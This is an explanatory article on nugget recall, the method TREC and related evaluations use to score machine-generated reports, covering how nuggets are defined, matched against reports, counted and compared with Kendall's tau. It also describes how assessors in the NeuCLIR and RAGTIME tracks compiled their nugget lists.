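# Nugget recall: how key facts are defined, matched and counted when generated reports are scored

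## Scoring a report by the facts it contains

Nugget recall is a score for written reports, mostly ones that software generates. People first list the facts, called nuggets, that a good report on the subject should contain. The score is the share of these nuggets that a report conveys correctly. Researchers use it mainly in shared evaluations, where many teams' systems answer the same requests and one group of judges marks all the results.

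*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical request. An archaeologist leading an expedition in South America wants a report of no more than 2,000 characters on theories about how the Inca built Machu Picchu and what its structures were for. The system has to search about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian for useful ones, write the report in English and cite the articles that back each claim.

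A report request has no single right answer. Two competent writers working from the same articles would emphasize different points and word them differently. In an early evaluation, Donna Harman and Paul Over found marked differences between summaries written by different people. Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, take this as a warning for reports too. A judge therefore cannot conclude that a report is bad just because it differs from a good one.

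One simple way to score a report is to count the words it shares with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE, a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for scoring summaries, counts how many of the reference's words, or short sequences of words, appear in the machine's text. If a reference on the highest-grossing film contains the sentence "Avatar retook the title in 2021", a report with "Avatar retook the title in 2012" matches five of the six words but gets the year wrong. A report with "Two years after Endgame took the record, Cameron's film won it back" is correct but matches only the word "the". Mayfield and colleagues also object that somebody has to write a reference report for every request, which is expensive, and that ROUGE ignores citations.

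### Recall and precision

Nugget recall still relies on a reference that a person prepared in advance, but the reference is a list of facts instead of a finished text. The arithmetic comes from document search, where recall and precision have long been standard measures. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that a system found, and precision is the share of the documents it returned that are relevant.

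Suppose a collection holds 20 documents relevant to Machu Picchu's construction. One search system returns 10 documents, of which 8 are relevant. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and its recall is 8/20, or 0.4. Another system returns 100 documents, of which 18 are relevant. Its recall is higher, at 0.9, but its precision is only 0.18. Returning the entire collection would give perfect recall but be useless to the reader, so evaluations seldom report recall alone.

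Nugget recall is the number of nuggets a report conveys correctly, divided by the number of nuggets on the list. The nuggets take the place of the relevant documents in document recall. Mayfield and colleagues give the example of a request about the film record with five nuggets, including the year in which *Avatar* regained first place. Their sample report conveys three of the five and scores 0.6. A report can convey a nugget in any wording, so the sentence about Cameron's film earns credit, but the one with the wrong year earns none.

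Precision is harder to apply to reports than recall, because a report has no obvious number of "returned facts" to divide by. Mayfield and colleagues count sentences instead. Lawrie and colleagues do the same and call the measure sentence support, which is the share of a report's sentences that their citations back. A report can do well on recall and badly on sentence support, or the reverse. In the RAGTIME evaluation, no system ranked first on both.

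### How a TREC evaluation runs

Most of the evidence about nugget recall comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US Department of Defense started it in 1992 to give researchers large shared tests of search systems, according to NIST's *About TREC*. TREC is divided into tracks, each with its own task. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a track that received more than 150 submissions in TREC's 34th year.

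The cycle begins with a collection of documents and a set of requests, which older evaluations call topics or questions. Assessors usually write the requests, and they also do the judging later. Before a RAGTIME request went out, a pair of assessors had to check that the collection could support it. At least two of the four languages had to have documents with essential facts, and at least ten documents had to contain something worth reporting. Participating teams, mainly from universities and companies, then run their systems on every request and send the output to NIST. One system's output for the whole set of requests is called a run, and a team may submit several.

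Assessors cannot read four million articles for each request, so TREC uses pooling. The organisers merge the top results from all the runs, remove duplicates and give the assessors only the merged set. If one run returns articles 1, 2 and 3, another returns 2, 3 and 4, and another returns 1, 3 and 5, the assessors read five articles instead of nine. In TREC's main search track, according to the university lecture *Test Collections*, teams submitted their top 1,000 documents for each of 50 topics, and the pool took the top 100 from each run. RAGTIME used a shallower pool, which combined the first three documents cited in each report sentence with the top three from each run in a separate search task.

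Scoring in a search evaluation then counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant. This assumption weakens as collections grow, because a pool of fixed size covers less and less of them, and Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues argue in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* that it must fail at some point. Nugget lists have part of the same problem. Assessors draw many of their nuggets from pooled documents, so the lists favour what the participating systems found. A system built a year later might cite a good article that no participant retrieved, and get no credit because nobody has linked that article to a nugget. Mayfield and colleagues recommend that assessors add their own searches to the pool, which helps but takes more of their limited time. In TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and a language model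 writes an answer from the results, teams submitted 146 runs on 301 requests. The assessors got through 45 of the runs, and had fully judged 56 requests when Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *The Great Nugget Recall*.

A run's overall score is the average of its scores on the individual requests, so each request counts equally, however many nuggets it has. For example, a run that conveys 3 of 5 nuggets on one request and 2 of 20 on another scores 0.6 and 0.1, for an average of 0.35. Pooling all 25 nuggets would instead give 5/25, or 0.2, because the request with 20 nuggets would count four times as much as the other.

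An average score like 0.35 means little by itself. The best runs on RAGTIME's short multilingual reports covered only about 23 percent of the nuggets in the human judgments. That may reflect weak systems, but the figure also depends on how many nuggets the assessors wrote down, how strictly they judged, and how much fits into 2,000 characters. NIST slides on this style of evaluation describe its scores as relative, meant to show which systems do better than others. A change in the judging is therefore a problem if it reorders the systems, but not if it raises or lowers every score by the same amount.

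### Comparing two rankings with Kendall's tau

To tell how much a ranking has changed, researchers in this field usually calculate Kendall's tau. It compares two rankings of the same systems pair by pair. For each pair, either both rankings put the same system ahead or they disagree, and then

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs).

With *N* systems there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

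Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, supplies real numbers to try this on. Two assessors separately scored eight systems, labelled A to H, with a measure that combines nugget recall and answer length. Four of the eight will do for a start:

| System | Score from the question's author | Rank | Score from the second assessor | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.606 | 1 | 0.687 | 1 |
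| D | 0.568 | 2 | 0.669 | 3 |
| G | 0.562 | 3 | 0.671 | 2 |
| E | 0.555 | 4 | 0.657 | 4 |

Four systems make six pairs: A–D, A–G, A–E, D–G, D–E and G–E. The assessors rank five of them in the same order and disagree on D–G, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The second assessor gave every system a higher score than the first did, but this doesn't affect tau.

With all eight systems included, D and G are still the only two that change places, but there are now 28 pairs, so tau is (27 − 1)/28, or 0.93. The same minor swap lowers tau much more among four systems than among eight, so a tau value is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems were ranked.

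Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, give a more intuitive interpretation of tau. If *p* is the chance that two rankings put a randomly chosen pair of systems in the same order, then tau equals 2*p* − 1. A tau of 0.67 means the rankings agree on five pairs in six, and a tau of 0.9 means they agree on 95 percent of pairs. Researchers often treat two rankings as practically equivalent at 0.9, but this convention is looser than it sounds. The 45 judged runs of the 2024 RAG track make 990 pairs, so two rankings could disagree on 49 pairs and still reach 0.9.

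Tau ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which matters when reading results. D and G were 0.006 apart for one assessor and 0.002 for the other, yet a disagreement over their order lowers tau as much as a disagreement over the order of the best and worst systems. Lawrie and colleagues therefore also report a variant that penalizes swaps less when the systems' scores are close.

Tau also ignores where in the ranking the disagreements fall. Yilmaz and colleagues show how this can mislead, using data from the eighth TREC. They ranked the search systems twice, once with the full judgments and once with a pool that held only the first document from each run. Tau between the two rankings was 0.733, which makes the small pool look like a fair substitute. Among the ten worst systems tau was 0.955, so the small pool ordered them almost perfectly. Among the ten best it was −0.378, which means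 the small pool put them closer to reverse order than to the right one. People choosing a system to build on care most about the top of the ranking, so Yilmaz and colleagues propose a replacement that gives errors there more weight. Tau remains the usual choice, however, and Upadhyay and colleagues call it standard practice.

Nearly every tau value for nugget scores depends on whether researchers average before or after comparing rankings. They can average each run's scores over all requests and then compare the two resulting rankings, which gives a run-level tau. Or they can compare the rankings separately for each request and average the tau values. The run-level tau tends to be higher because odd judgments on single requests partly cancel out in the averages. It shows whether a scoring method can pick the better system overall. The per-request tau is a better guide to whether the method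 can be trusted on a particular report, which is a stricter test.

### From definition questions to reports

The method grew out of questions that have no short answer. *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) explains that the track began to require exact answers that year, whereas it had previously accepted a snippet of text containing the answer. Questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" or "What is mold?" have no single exact answer. Voorhees's paper on definition questions, also from 2003, reports a pilot evaluation of such questions for AQUAINT, a US defence research programme. Six contractors submitted eight runs on 25 questions, and NIST assessors listed the facts, or nuggets, that each definition should include and marked which answers contained them. TREC added definition questions the same year, alongside questions with a single short answer and questions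 that call for a list. Researchers on automatic summarisation developed a similar idea at NIST's Document Understanding Conference, which ran from 2001 to 2007. Its assessors split a human summary into clauses and checked how much of each clause a machine's summary expressed. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the pyramid method, which weights a fact by the number of human summaries that contain it. Pradeep and colleagues trace nuggets to the question-answering track, while Mayfield and colleagues trace them to summarisation. The dates suggest that question answering came first, though Voorhees took the use of answer length as a stand-in for precision from the summarisation work. Interest revived in 2024, once language models could write long answers with citations and researchers needed a way to score them. Mayfield and colleagues published ARGUE, a framework for scoring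 cited reports, and NeuCLIR, a TREC track on searching across languages, used it for report writing that year. The RAG track returned to Voorhees's procedure, with language models doing part of the assessors' work. RAGTIME took over from NeuCLIR in 2025, and the RAG track was still running in 2026, when a participants' paper, *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), cited Voorhees's overview of the 2003 track. The RAG track writes its nuggets as short statements of fact, while ARGUE uses questions with a set of acceptable answers.

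## What counts as a nugget

To calculate recall, evaluators must first divide text into units they can count, called nuggets. They have defined a nugget as a fact that an assessor can judge with a yes or no, as a short statement, or as a question with a set of acceptable answers. All three can hold the same information, but they lead to different scores when a report is vague, unusually detailed or at odds with its sources.

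### One fact in three forms

In the 2003 pilot, Voorhees defined a nugget as a fact for which the assessor could make a yes-or-no decision about whether a response contained it. The assessors kept their lists short. For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" one of them wrote six entries: actor, accident, treatment/therapy, spinal cord injury activist, written an autobiography, and human embryo research activist. "Accident" leaves out what happened to Reeve, but the assessor who wrote the list also marked the responses and knew what it meant.

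A year later Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, called a nugget an "atomic" piece of information and added two conditions. The assessor had to find it interesting, and it could not repeat anything from the earlier questions about the same subject. (The 2004 track asked several questions about each subject and ended with a request for anything else worth knowing.)

In the 2024 RAG track, assessors worked with nuggets that were short phrases or sentences a stranger could understand. Pradeep and colleagues had a language model draft many of them and told it to use 1 to 12 words. The finished nuggets averaged about seven or eight tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For a query about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the Atlantic trade in goods and enslaved people, one nugget was "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms". A nugget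 stands for an idea, so its wording need not occur in any source.

In ARGUE, a nugget is a question paired with its answers. Mayfield and colleagues require at least one document in the collection to express each answer, and the assessor records which documents support which answers. A report gets credit for a nugget by answering the question and citing a suitable document.

The table shows Reeve's accident in all three forms. Only the first row is a real entry from the pilot. The other two rewrite it with made-up article numbers, and the two answers paraphrase wording from a response that the pilot's assessor marked.

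| Form | The nugget |
|---|---|
| Entry on a 2003 list | accident |
| Short statement | A riding accident paralysed Christopher Reeve |
| Question with answers | What paralysed Christopher Reeve? "A fall from his horse" (articles 4 and 9); "a show-jumping accident" (article 7) |

Nuggets still take different forms. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines a nugget as a short question-and-answer pair, a fact or a claim. It also describes GINGER, a report-writing system whose nuggets are passages copied word for word from its sources, whereas the RAG track records ideas.

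Researchers sometimes convert nuggets from one form to another. For the evaluation in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), a language model wrote a question for each claim. This step involves a choice because, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DoGMaTiQ*, a statement combines what the reader wants to know with the answer, while a question separates them. "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms" could become "What did African rulers receive for slaves?" or "How did African rulers obtain firearms?" A report that mentions only textiles answers the first question, though not with a listed answer, and does not answer the second.

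### Atomic for the assessor

Under Voorhees's test in the 2004 track, a nugget was atomic if the assessor could make a binary decision about whether it appeared in a response. "Accident" passes, although an assessor could have listed the horse, the injury and the date of Reeve's accident separately. "Reeve's acting and activism" fails, because a response might cover only the acting, and the assessor could then answer neither yes nor no. This test is weaker than requiring a smallest unit of meaning, which the word "atomic" suggests and which later writers have taken it to mean. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), for example, summarises Voorhees's nugget as a "minimal, atomic claim".

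In a trial before the 2003 pilot, Voorhees found that assessors could not workably list every concept in a response, which was a practical reason not to look for the smallest units. Her example is the phrase "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". An assessor might count one concept (Reeve has a new television role) or separate the day, the network, the role and the fact that the film is a remake. None of these counts is wrong. *LongRecall* (2025) similarly allows a fact in a long answer to be a compound, as long as it makes sense without its surrounding text. The reference and the generated answer should be split into facts at the same level of detail, because that level affects how reliable the recall figure is.

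Assessors in the 2024 RAG track gave a clear yes or no in more than nine out of ten nugget judgments, although they could also choose "partial support". They used that label for 3.5 percent of their judgments on nuggets they had written themselves, and for 6.6 percent on nuggets they had edited from a language model's draft. The two figures come from different queries. They are also only a rough check on how often nuggets allow a clear answer, because a vague report can cause a partial verdict as easily as a poorly defined nugget can.

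Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* that assessors revised their questions until each was atomic and a phrase could answer it. The practice questions released before the evaluation had not been revised this way, and the organisers warned participants that some of them were compound.

Atomicity in this sense leaves a lot of freedom in how finely to divide information into nuggets. In RAGTIME's dry run, software turned passages that assessors had highlighted into nugget questions, with an average of 146.1 per request. In the main task, the assessors wrote the questions themselves and averaged 16.0. The requests were different, and the assessors were also choosing what mattered, so finer division explains only part of the gap. Both sets were used with reports of 2,000 characters, which leaves about 125 characters per nugget when there are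 16 nuggets and fewer than 14 when there are 146. Fourteen characters is too few to state most facts, so no system could have reached full recall in the dry run.

### What splitting a nugget does to the score

Suppose a list of five nuggets about Reeve includes "A riding accident in 1995 paralysed Reeve". The assessor then splits that nugget into "A riding accident paralysed Reeve" and "The accident happened in 1995", and leaves the other four unchanged. If a report must convey a whole nugget to earn credit, three invented reports would score as follows.

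| Report | What it conveys | Five nuggets | Six nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the accident, its year and two other nuggets | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| B | three other nuggets, nothing on the accident | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| C | the accident without its year, and two other nuggets | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The same three reports rank differently on the two lists. On the first, A and B tie ahead of C. On the second, A comes first, and B and C tie behind it.

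Suppose a report conveys *m* of *N* nuggets and the assessor splits one of the *N* into *k* parts. If the report conveys all the parts, its recall becomes (*m* + *k* − 1)/(*N* + *k* − 1). If it conveys none of them, its recall falls to *m*/(*N* + *k* − 1). Either way, the score is the same as if the assessor had kept the nugget whole and counted it *k* times. An assessor who knows one side of a subject well, and so divides it more finely, unintentionally gives that side more weight.

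Pradeep and colleagues print five of the nuggets that assessors edited for the African rulers query, with the marks for a sample answer. The answer conveyed that African rulers sold slaves to European traders. It missed three nuggets that each name a group they sold (war captives, criminals and debtors) and one about lasting harm to Africa. Its recall on these five is 1/5, or 0.2. If the assessors had put the three groups into a single nugget, it would be 1/3, or 0.33. The track's main score would have stayed the same, because it counts only vital nuggets, those a good answer must contain, and the assessors had marked the three groups as welcome but not required.

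Li and colleagues argue that duplicate nuggets are easier to merge when they are written as questions. Suppose one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres. They argue that a list of statements would include both and count the height twice, while a list of questions would have one nugget with two permissible answers. Software that collects statements from thousands of passages does face this problem, and questions make merging easier, but there are other ways to avoid duplicates. A person drawing up a list is unlikely to enter the same height twice, and the RAG track's instructions to its language model already ask for a list without redundant information.

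Writing a nugget as a question also lets an assessor state how many of its answers a report must give. In ARGUE, the assessor can join the answers with OR, so that any one is enough, or with AND, so that the report needs all of them. Suppose the question is "Whom did African rulers sell to European traders?", the answers are the three groups, and a report mentions only the debtors. The report earns the whole nugget with OR and nothing with AND. If each group were a separate statement, it would earn one nugget out of three. RAGTIME's organisers used OR for every nugget, which is simple but gives full credit to incomplete answers.

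### Dates, death tolls and missing information

Mayfield and colleagues justify their list of answers with an example about dates. Suppose the documents date an event to 26 June, and the assessor thinks "June" is precise enough. If the nugget is the statement "The event took place in June", a report that gives 26 June correctly matches it, but so does a report that wrongly gives 12 June. Changing the statement to "The event took place on 26 June" rules out the wrong date, but also rules out "June", which the assessor wanted to accept.

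The solution is to list both "June" and "26 June" as answers to one question, as their film request does with a year, a month and a day. Whoever marks the report can then see that "12 June" conflicts with the exact date. But a marker who stops at the first listed answer that fits will find "June" inside "12 June" and still award the credit.

Sources can also disagree. For example, one article about an earthquake might report 40 deaths, and another, written a week later, might report 112. Mayfield and colleagues borrow the hopper from summarisation research, which groups descriptions that refer to the same thing but differ in some details. The assessor can then use one nugget for the death toll and accept either figure, instead of creating a separate nugget for each.

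The choice depends on what the reader wants. A hopper makes sense for a general report on the earthquake, since the reader needs a toll and the documents support both figures. For a report on how different news services covered the earthquake, the difference between 40 and 112 may be what the reader needs to know, and a hopper would hide it. Mayfield and colleagues leave the decision to the assessor.

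A hopper can give credit for an outdated figure. A system that finds only the first day's article and reports 40 deaths gets the same credit as one that finds the final count. ARGUE has no built-in way to favor the later number, because it assumes that the documents in the collection are truthful and leaves checking them outside the framework. An assessor who wants the final count has to write a question that asks for it, such as "How many deaths had officials confirmed a week later?"

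A nugget written as a question can also cover information that the collection lacks. Someone might ask how many labourers built Machu Picchu when no article in the collection gives a number. A good report should say that the number is missing, and a system that invents one should not be rewarded. Mayfield and colleagues therefore allow a nugget for something that the request explicitly asks for but the collection doesn't contain. Such a nugget can be a question with an empty list of answers. A sentence reporting that the collection has no such information earns credit if the assessor has listed the gap, and counts against the report if not.

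TREC had tried something similar with short factual questions. In the 2004 track, 22 of the 230 questions had no known answer in the collection, and the right response to those was "NIL". Voorhees reports that the most accurate run found 55 percent of the unanswerable questions and that 86 percent of its NIL answers were correct, which works out to 12 of 14. The second most accurate run found 86 percent of the unanswerable questions, but only 25 percent of its NIL answers were correct, or about 19 of 77. A scoring scheme therefore has to penalise false reports of absence as well as reward true ones.

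Gaps like these are common when several collections share a set of requests. NeuCLIR used each request three times, for reports based on Chinese, Persian or Russian news. The average request had about 14 nugget questions, of which 2.57 had no answer in the Chinese collection, 3.45 in the Persian and 0.86 in the Russian. If an evaluation kept such questions on the list but gave no credit for reporting the gap, the best possible recall on the Persian collection would be about 0.75. These figures are provisional, because a question counts as unanswerable when nobody has found an answer, and the collections hold millions of articles.

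### Nuggets as opinions

Mayfield and colleagues argue that a nugget is an opinion, so two competent assessors can draw up different lists of nuggets for the same request without either having made a mistake.

One argument for treating nuggets as a matter of personal judgment comes from document search. Judges of search results have long disagreed about which documents are relevant to a request. If relevance were a fact about a document, these disagreements would be errors, and there would be too many for anyone to agree on which documents were relevant to a topic. Search evaluation avoids this problem by treating relevance as one person's judgment about what serves a given need. Nuggets take the place of relevant documents in recall, so what counts as a nugget should also be treated as one person's judgment.

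Reports are also much shorter than the documents behind them, so somebody has to decide what to leave out, and the documents alone don't determine that choice. Lawrie and colleagues told RAGTIME's assessors to consider the requester's background when making it. To see how much the background matters, they issued eleven of the main task's problem statements twice, each time with a different description of the person asking. An archaeologist and a travel agent could both ask how the Inca built Machu Picchu and reasonably want different information in a 2,000-character report.

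The assessor's opinion determines which facts belong on the list, but not whether they are true. For example, whether Christopher Reeve wrote an autobiography is a question of fact, but the assessor decides whether a short account of him should mention it. Voorhees had already included this judgment in the 2004 definition, which required a nugget to be interesting "in the assessor's opinion". Li and colleagues call the creation of nugget lists inherently subjective, whether people or software do it.

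If nuggets are opinions, they should be the opinions of the person who wanted the report. Mayfield and colleagues conclude that the author of the request should also be its assessor. This burdens the organisers, because the same person has to be available when the request is written and again when the reports come in, possibly months later. The RAG track followed the principle in part by having the same assessor create a nugget list and match it against the answers.

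In RAGTIME, no assessor could create the nuggets alone, because none read all four languages. Assessors who knew a language picked out the useful facts and wrote them in English, and one person composed the nuggets from the combined facts. The list still reflected one person's opinion of what the report should contain, although it depended on what colleagues had thought worth translating.

A system can lose marks because of one assessor's taste. A report might include five well-chosen facts that the assessor happened not to list, and get nothing for any of them. Mayfield and colleagues accept that this will happen and that a writer may reasonably see a nugget where the assessor did not. They recommend not penalising a sentence that accurately reflects its citation, because it might be a valid nugget "in someone's eyes". A length limit should stop systems from exploiting this by filling their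 reports with facts in the hope that some will match. If several people have written reference reports, an evaluation can also use the pyramid method's weights. Otherwise, the organisers may ignore the problem if they decide that one person's taste will not change the order of systems that really differ in quality.

Leaving extra facts unpenalised only partly answers the objection, because it protects a report's precision but not its recall. The teams' short multilingual reports in RAGTIME averaged between about 7 and 19 sentences, so each sentence used for an unlisted fact takes up room that a listed one could have filled. The claim that systems will keep the same order has to be tested. Voorhees's pilot supports it, but covered only eight systems. Each assessor in the pilot drew up a separate list, and the rankings were nearly identical.

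NeuCLIR's records suggest that a list may not include everything its author considers essential. While marking reports, assessors could flag a fact that the request needed and that should have been on the list. Lawrie and colleagues counted the flagged facts that the reports' citations supported, and found an average of 1.57 per report based on Chinese news, 1.89 for Persian and 0.55 for Russian. One or two missing facts per report is a noticeable share when a list has about 14 questions. The assessors recognised these facts as essential only after seeing them in a system's report. On this evidence, some apparent differences in taste are oversights.

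### Facts that fit the definition badly

Mayfield and colleagues concede that nuggets written as questions with answers suit simple facts better than complex information, especially when a report needs several sentences to express one nugget. They hope to extend the framework with complex questions and logical combinations of documents.

Causal chains are hard to divide into nuggets. Suppose a drought ruined a harvest, the price of grain doubled, and riots followed. An assessor could write one nugget for each of the three events, and each would be easy to judge. But a report that mentions all three and blames the riots on a new tax would then score three out of three while getting the explanation wrong. If the assessor instead puts the whole chain into one nugget, a report that explains only two of the three steps is hard to mark as a clear yes or no. Adding a nugget for each causal link,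 such as "the price rise caused the riots", catches the mistaken explanation. However, a report that earns this nugget has also mentioned the price rise and the riots, so it gets credit for overlapping information.

The RAG track's lists include causal nuggets, such as the claim that African rulers' trade "led to increased internal slavery". The language model that graded the sample answer marked this nugget as partially supported, the kind of verdict the yes-or-no condition was meant to prevent.

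When a nugget makes a comparison, its match can depend on how much a marker may infer. For example, the nugget might be "Drug A lowers blood pressure more than drug B", while the report gives a reduction of 12 points for A in one paragraph and 8 points for B in another, and never compares them. Pradeep and colleagues expect whoever matches nuggets to use inference and reasoning, so a marker could fairly accept the report. But a marker who checks it sentence by sentence, as in ARGUE, finds no sentence that answers "Which drug lowers blood pressure more?" The question form also gives a system that knows nothing about either drug an even chance of naming the right one.

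ARGUE counts information as a nugget only if the documents state it. If one article covers drug A and another covers drug B, there may be no nugget that compares the two. Mayfield and colleagues recognise this limit and say their framework is better suited to reports that inform an analyst than to reports that produce new analysis. For many readers, though, a comparison that no single source makes is the most useful thing a report can offer.

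Disputed claims are the hardest to handle because the yes-or-no test checks whether a report contains a claim, regardless of whether the claim is disputed. The Machu Picchu request asks for "speculations and theories" about how the Inca built the site. Suppose some articles describe it as a royal estate and others as a religious sanctuary. If both answers are listed and joined by OR, as in RAGTIME, a report that states the royal estate theory as fact earns full credit. Joining them with AND would require both theories, but a report could still meet that requirement by stating both as fact.

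Automatic filtering can make this worse. Li and colleagues' software for writing nuggets uses a language model to remove any answer that looks implausible or contradictory next to the others. This is sensible for a question about the height of a statue, but on a contested subject it may delete one side of the argument, which is part of what the archaeologist asked for.

An assessor can avoid the problem by making the disagreement itself the nugget, such as "Scholars disagree about whether Machu Picchu was a royal estate or a religious sanctuary". A report that presents one theory as settled fact would then fail. The nugget can also name who holds which view. Both options depend on the assessor noticing that a claim is disputed, and the RAG track's lists show how easily a judgment can pass as a plain fact. One of the edited nuggets for the African rulers query is that their actions "had a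 lasting negative impact on Africa". It meets the definition because it is short and an assessor can easily tell whether an answer includes it. But how far the rulers' own actions caused lasting harm is a matter of historical interpretation, and an answer that leaves the question open gets the same mark as one that doesn't mention it.

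## How assessors draw up the list of nuggets

The facts that can earn credit depend on what the assessor thinks a reader needs and on what the assessor read before writing the nugget list. Evaluations differ a lot in what assessors read. Some assessors have built their lists from the answers that systems returned, some from a report they wrote themselves, and some from facts that colleagues collected in several languages.

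### Pooled answers in 2003 and 2004

In the 2003 pilot, the person who wrote a question also searched a set of news articles for its subject and wrote a definition, usually one or two paragraphs long. An assessor then read this definition and all the systems' responses and made one list of facts from both. Voorhees gave the two assessors for each question the same definition and responses, so their separate lists were probably more alike than if each had researched the subject alone.

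TREC adopted the procedure for its 2003 definition questions and kept it in 2004, when the last question about each subject asked for anything else of interest. According to Voorhees, NIST staff took possible subjects for 2004 from search engine logs. The final set had 65, among them Franz Kafka, Club Med and the Hale-Bopp comet. Assessors had to imagine an average reader of American newspapers who comes across a name and wants to know more. Each assessor chose a subject, wrote questions about it, and searched the news collection for answers, noting any other interesting facts. An assessor who knew nothing about the subject began with a Google search. The staff then edited the questions heavily, mainly because most of them needed an answer in the collection.

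Teams submitted 63 runs. For each subject, the assessor saw a single list of every run's answers to the final question, and used it with the notes from the earlier searches to write the nuggets. The nuggets could not include Kafka's birthplace, birth date, ethnic background or books, because earlier questions had already covered them.

Collecting candidate facts this way saves the assessor work, because they can look at everything the systems reported without reading the articles behind it. A participant can complain that the assessor rejected a fact, but hardly that the assessor never saw it. However, a fact that all the systems missed could reach the list only through the assessor's own notes. Such omissions do little harm when comparing the 63 runs, because adding a nugget that none of them conveys lowers every run's recall on that question by the same proportion. They can be unfair to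 a later system that does find the missing fact.

### Starting from documents or from an ideal report

ARGUE lets assessors either read documents and note what is important, or decide what a report ought to contain and then check which of those things the collection states. Reading first tends to favour facts that are easy to find, while deciding first favours facts the assessor already expects. Mayfield and colleagues let assessors combine the two approaches.

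They also suggest that the assessor write a model report before writing any nuggets. In their example about the highest-grossing films, each of the model report's five sentences supplies one of the five nuggets. The sentence about *Avengers: Endgame* replacing *Avatar* at the top in 2019 cites seven articles. The matching nugget is the question of when this happened. Its answers range from the year to the exact day, each with its own list of supporting articles. Two articles give different days, 20 and 21 July, and the assessor accepts both.

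Mayfield and colleagues advise controlling the number of nuggets. Each additional nugget takes time, because the assessor has to find the documents that support it and someone has to look for it in every report. But a short list gives erratic scores. With five nuggets, recall can take only six values, and one doubtful judgment moves it by 0.2, compared with about 0.06 for 16 nuggets. In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues also favor short lists when a language model does the marking, for reasons of cost and scale.

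Assessors exercise much of this control when they write the request. If a request is very broad, or the collection contains a great deal about it, finding all the nuggets takes too much work. Mayfield and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing requests for this reason excludes some that real users would make. They consider this worthwhile, as search evaluations traditionally have, but a good score on the narrower requests is weaker evidence of how well a system handles very broad ones.

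After choosing the nuggets, the assessor has to find the documents that support each answer. Mayfield and colleagues mention pooling, searching by hand and active learning as ways to do this. In active learning, a program learns from each document the assessor judges and picks out others that are likely to be relevant.

### The NeuCLIR pilot

The report-writing pilot in TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track followed most of this advice. To write each report request, assessors took a topic they had written for the track's search tasks and added a description of the reader and a fuller statement of what the report should cover. They then wrote an example report, decided which questions a good report would have to answer, and recorded the answers they already knew. NIST sent only the requests to the teams, which returned 51 runs.

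The assessors then went back to their lists and tidied the questions. They also read every article that the search judges had marked as relevant or that any report had cited, added the new answers they found, and linked every answer to the articles that contained it. They had written 59 requests but managed to assess only 20 or 21 for each language.

Reading the cited articles proved important because the search judges had not counted many of the articles with answers as relevant. Lawrie and colleagues compared the search judgments with the nugget judgments for the same articles. In Chinese, 541 of these articles answered at least one nugget question, but the search judges had counted only 169 of them, or 31 percent, as relevant. The share was 45 percent in Persian and 40 percent in Russian. An article may say too little about a topic to count as relevant and still contain a required fact.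 The gap is also larger because the scoring treats the second-lowest of the judges' four grades as irrelevant.

NeuCLIR's assessors chose their questions before any system had answered. Reading the cited articles gave them more answers to those questions, but they mostly left out facts that would have needed a new question. RAGTIME, NeuCLIR's successor, changed the order of work.

### RAGTIME 2025, from highlighted passage to nugget

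RAGTIME's assessors wrote requests in pairs, and each member of the pair could read one of the three languages other than English. They searched in two of the four languages, reading English articles or machine translations where necessary, and looked at no more than 30 documents in each language. This was enough to show that a report was possible, but they had not yet written any nuggets. The organisers accepted requests with many relevant articles because a report writer has to choose among them and the organisers did not intend to judge them all.

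After the teams had submitted their runs for the Machu Picchu request, the organisers pooled the articles that the runs had cited or ranked highest. Assessors divided the pool by language, so that someone who knew Arabic read the Arabic articles, for example. They graded each article, giving the top grade to those with information that belonged in a report's opening paragraph.

While reading, the assessors highlighted useful passages, but only the first time a piece of information appeared. They then wrote the important facts in English, with enough context for a colleague who had not seen the article. One assessor used the combined facts to work out the high-level questions that a good report for this reader should answer, picked the facts that addressed each question, and rewrote the important parts as pairs of questions and answers.

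The table follows one fact through these steps, with invented wording.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Highlighted passage | A paragraph in a Russian article about a geologist who studied cracks in the rock under the site |
| Fact in English | One geologist suggests that the Inca built Machu Picchu on fault lines because the broken rock was easier to quarry |
| High-level question | How did the Inca get and shape their stone? |
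| Nugget | Why might the Inca have built on fault lines? "The rock was already fractured"; "it made quarrying easier" |

Lawrie and colleagues report that assessors wrote 61 requests for the main task and completed this process for 34. In the dry run, the assessors stopped after highlighting. The software's lists for the 18 requests they assessed were about nine times as long as the lists in the main task.

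The missing steps explain much of this difference. In the dry run, nobody chose the high-level questions, so nobody set aside facts that did not help answer them. The highlighting rule also removes repetition only within one person's reading. If Arabic, Chinese and Russian articles all report the geologist's theory, three people can highlight it. In the main task, a person composing the list could see that these were the same fact, whereas in the dry run software had to match them.

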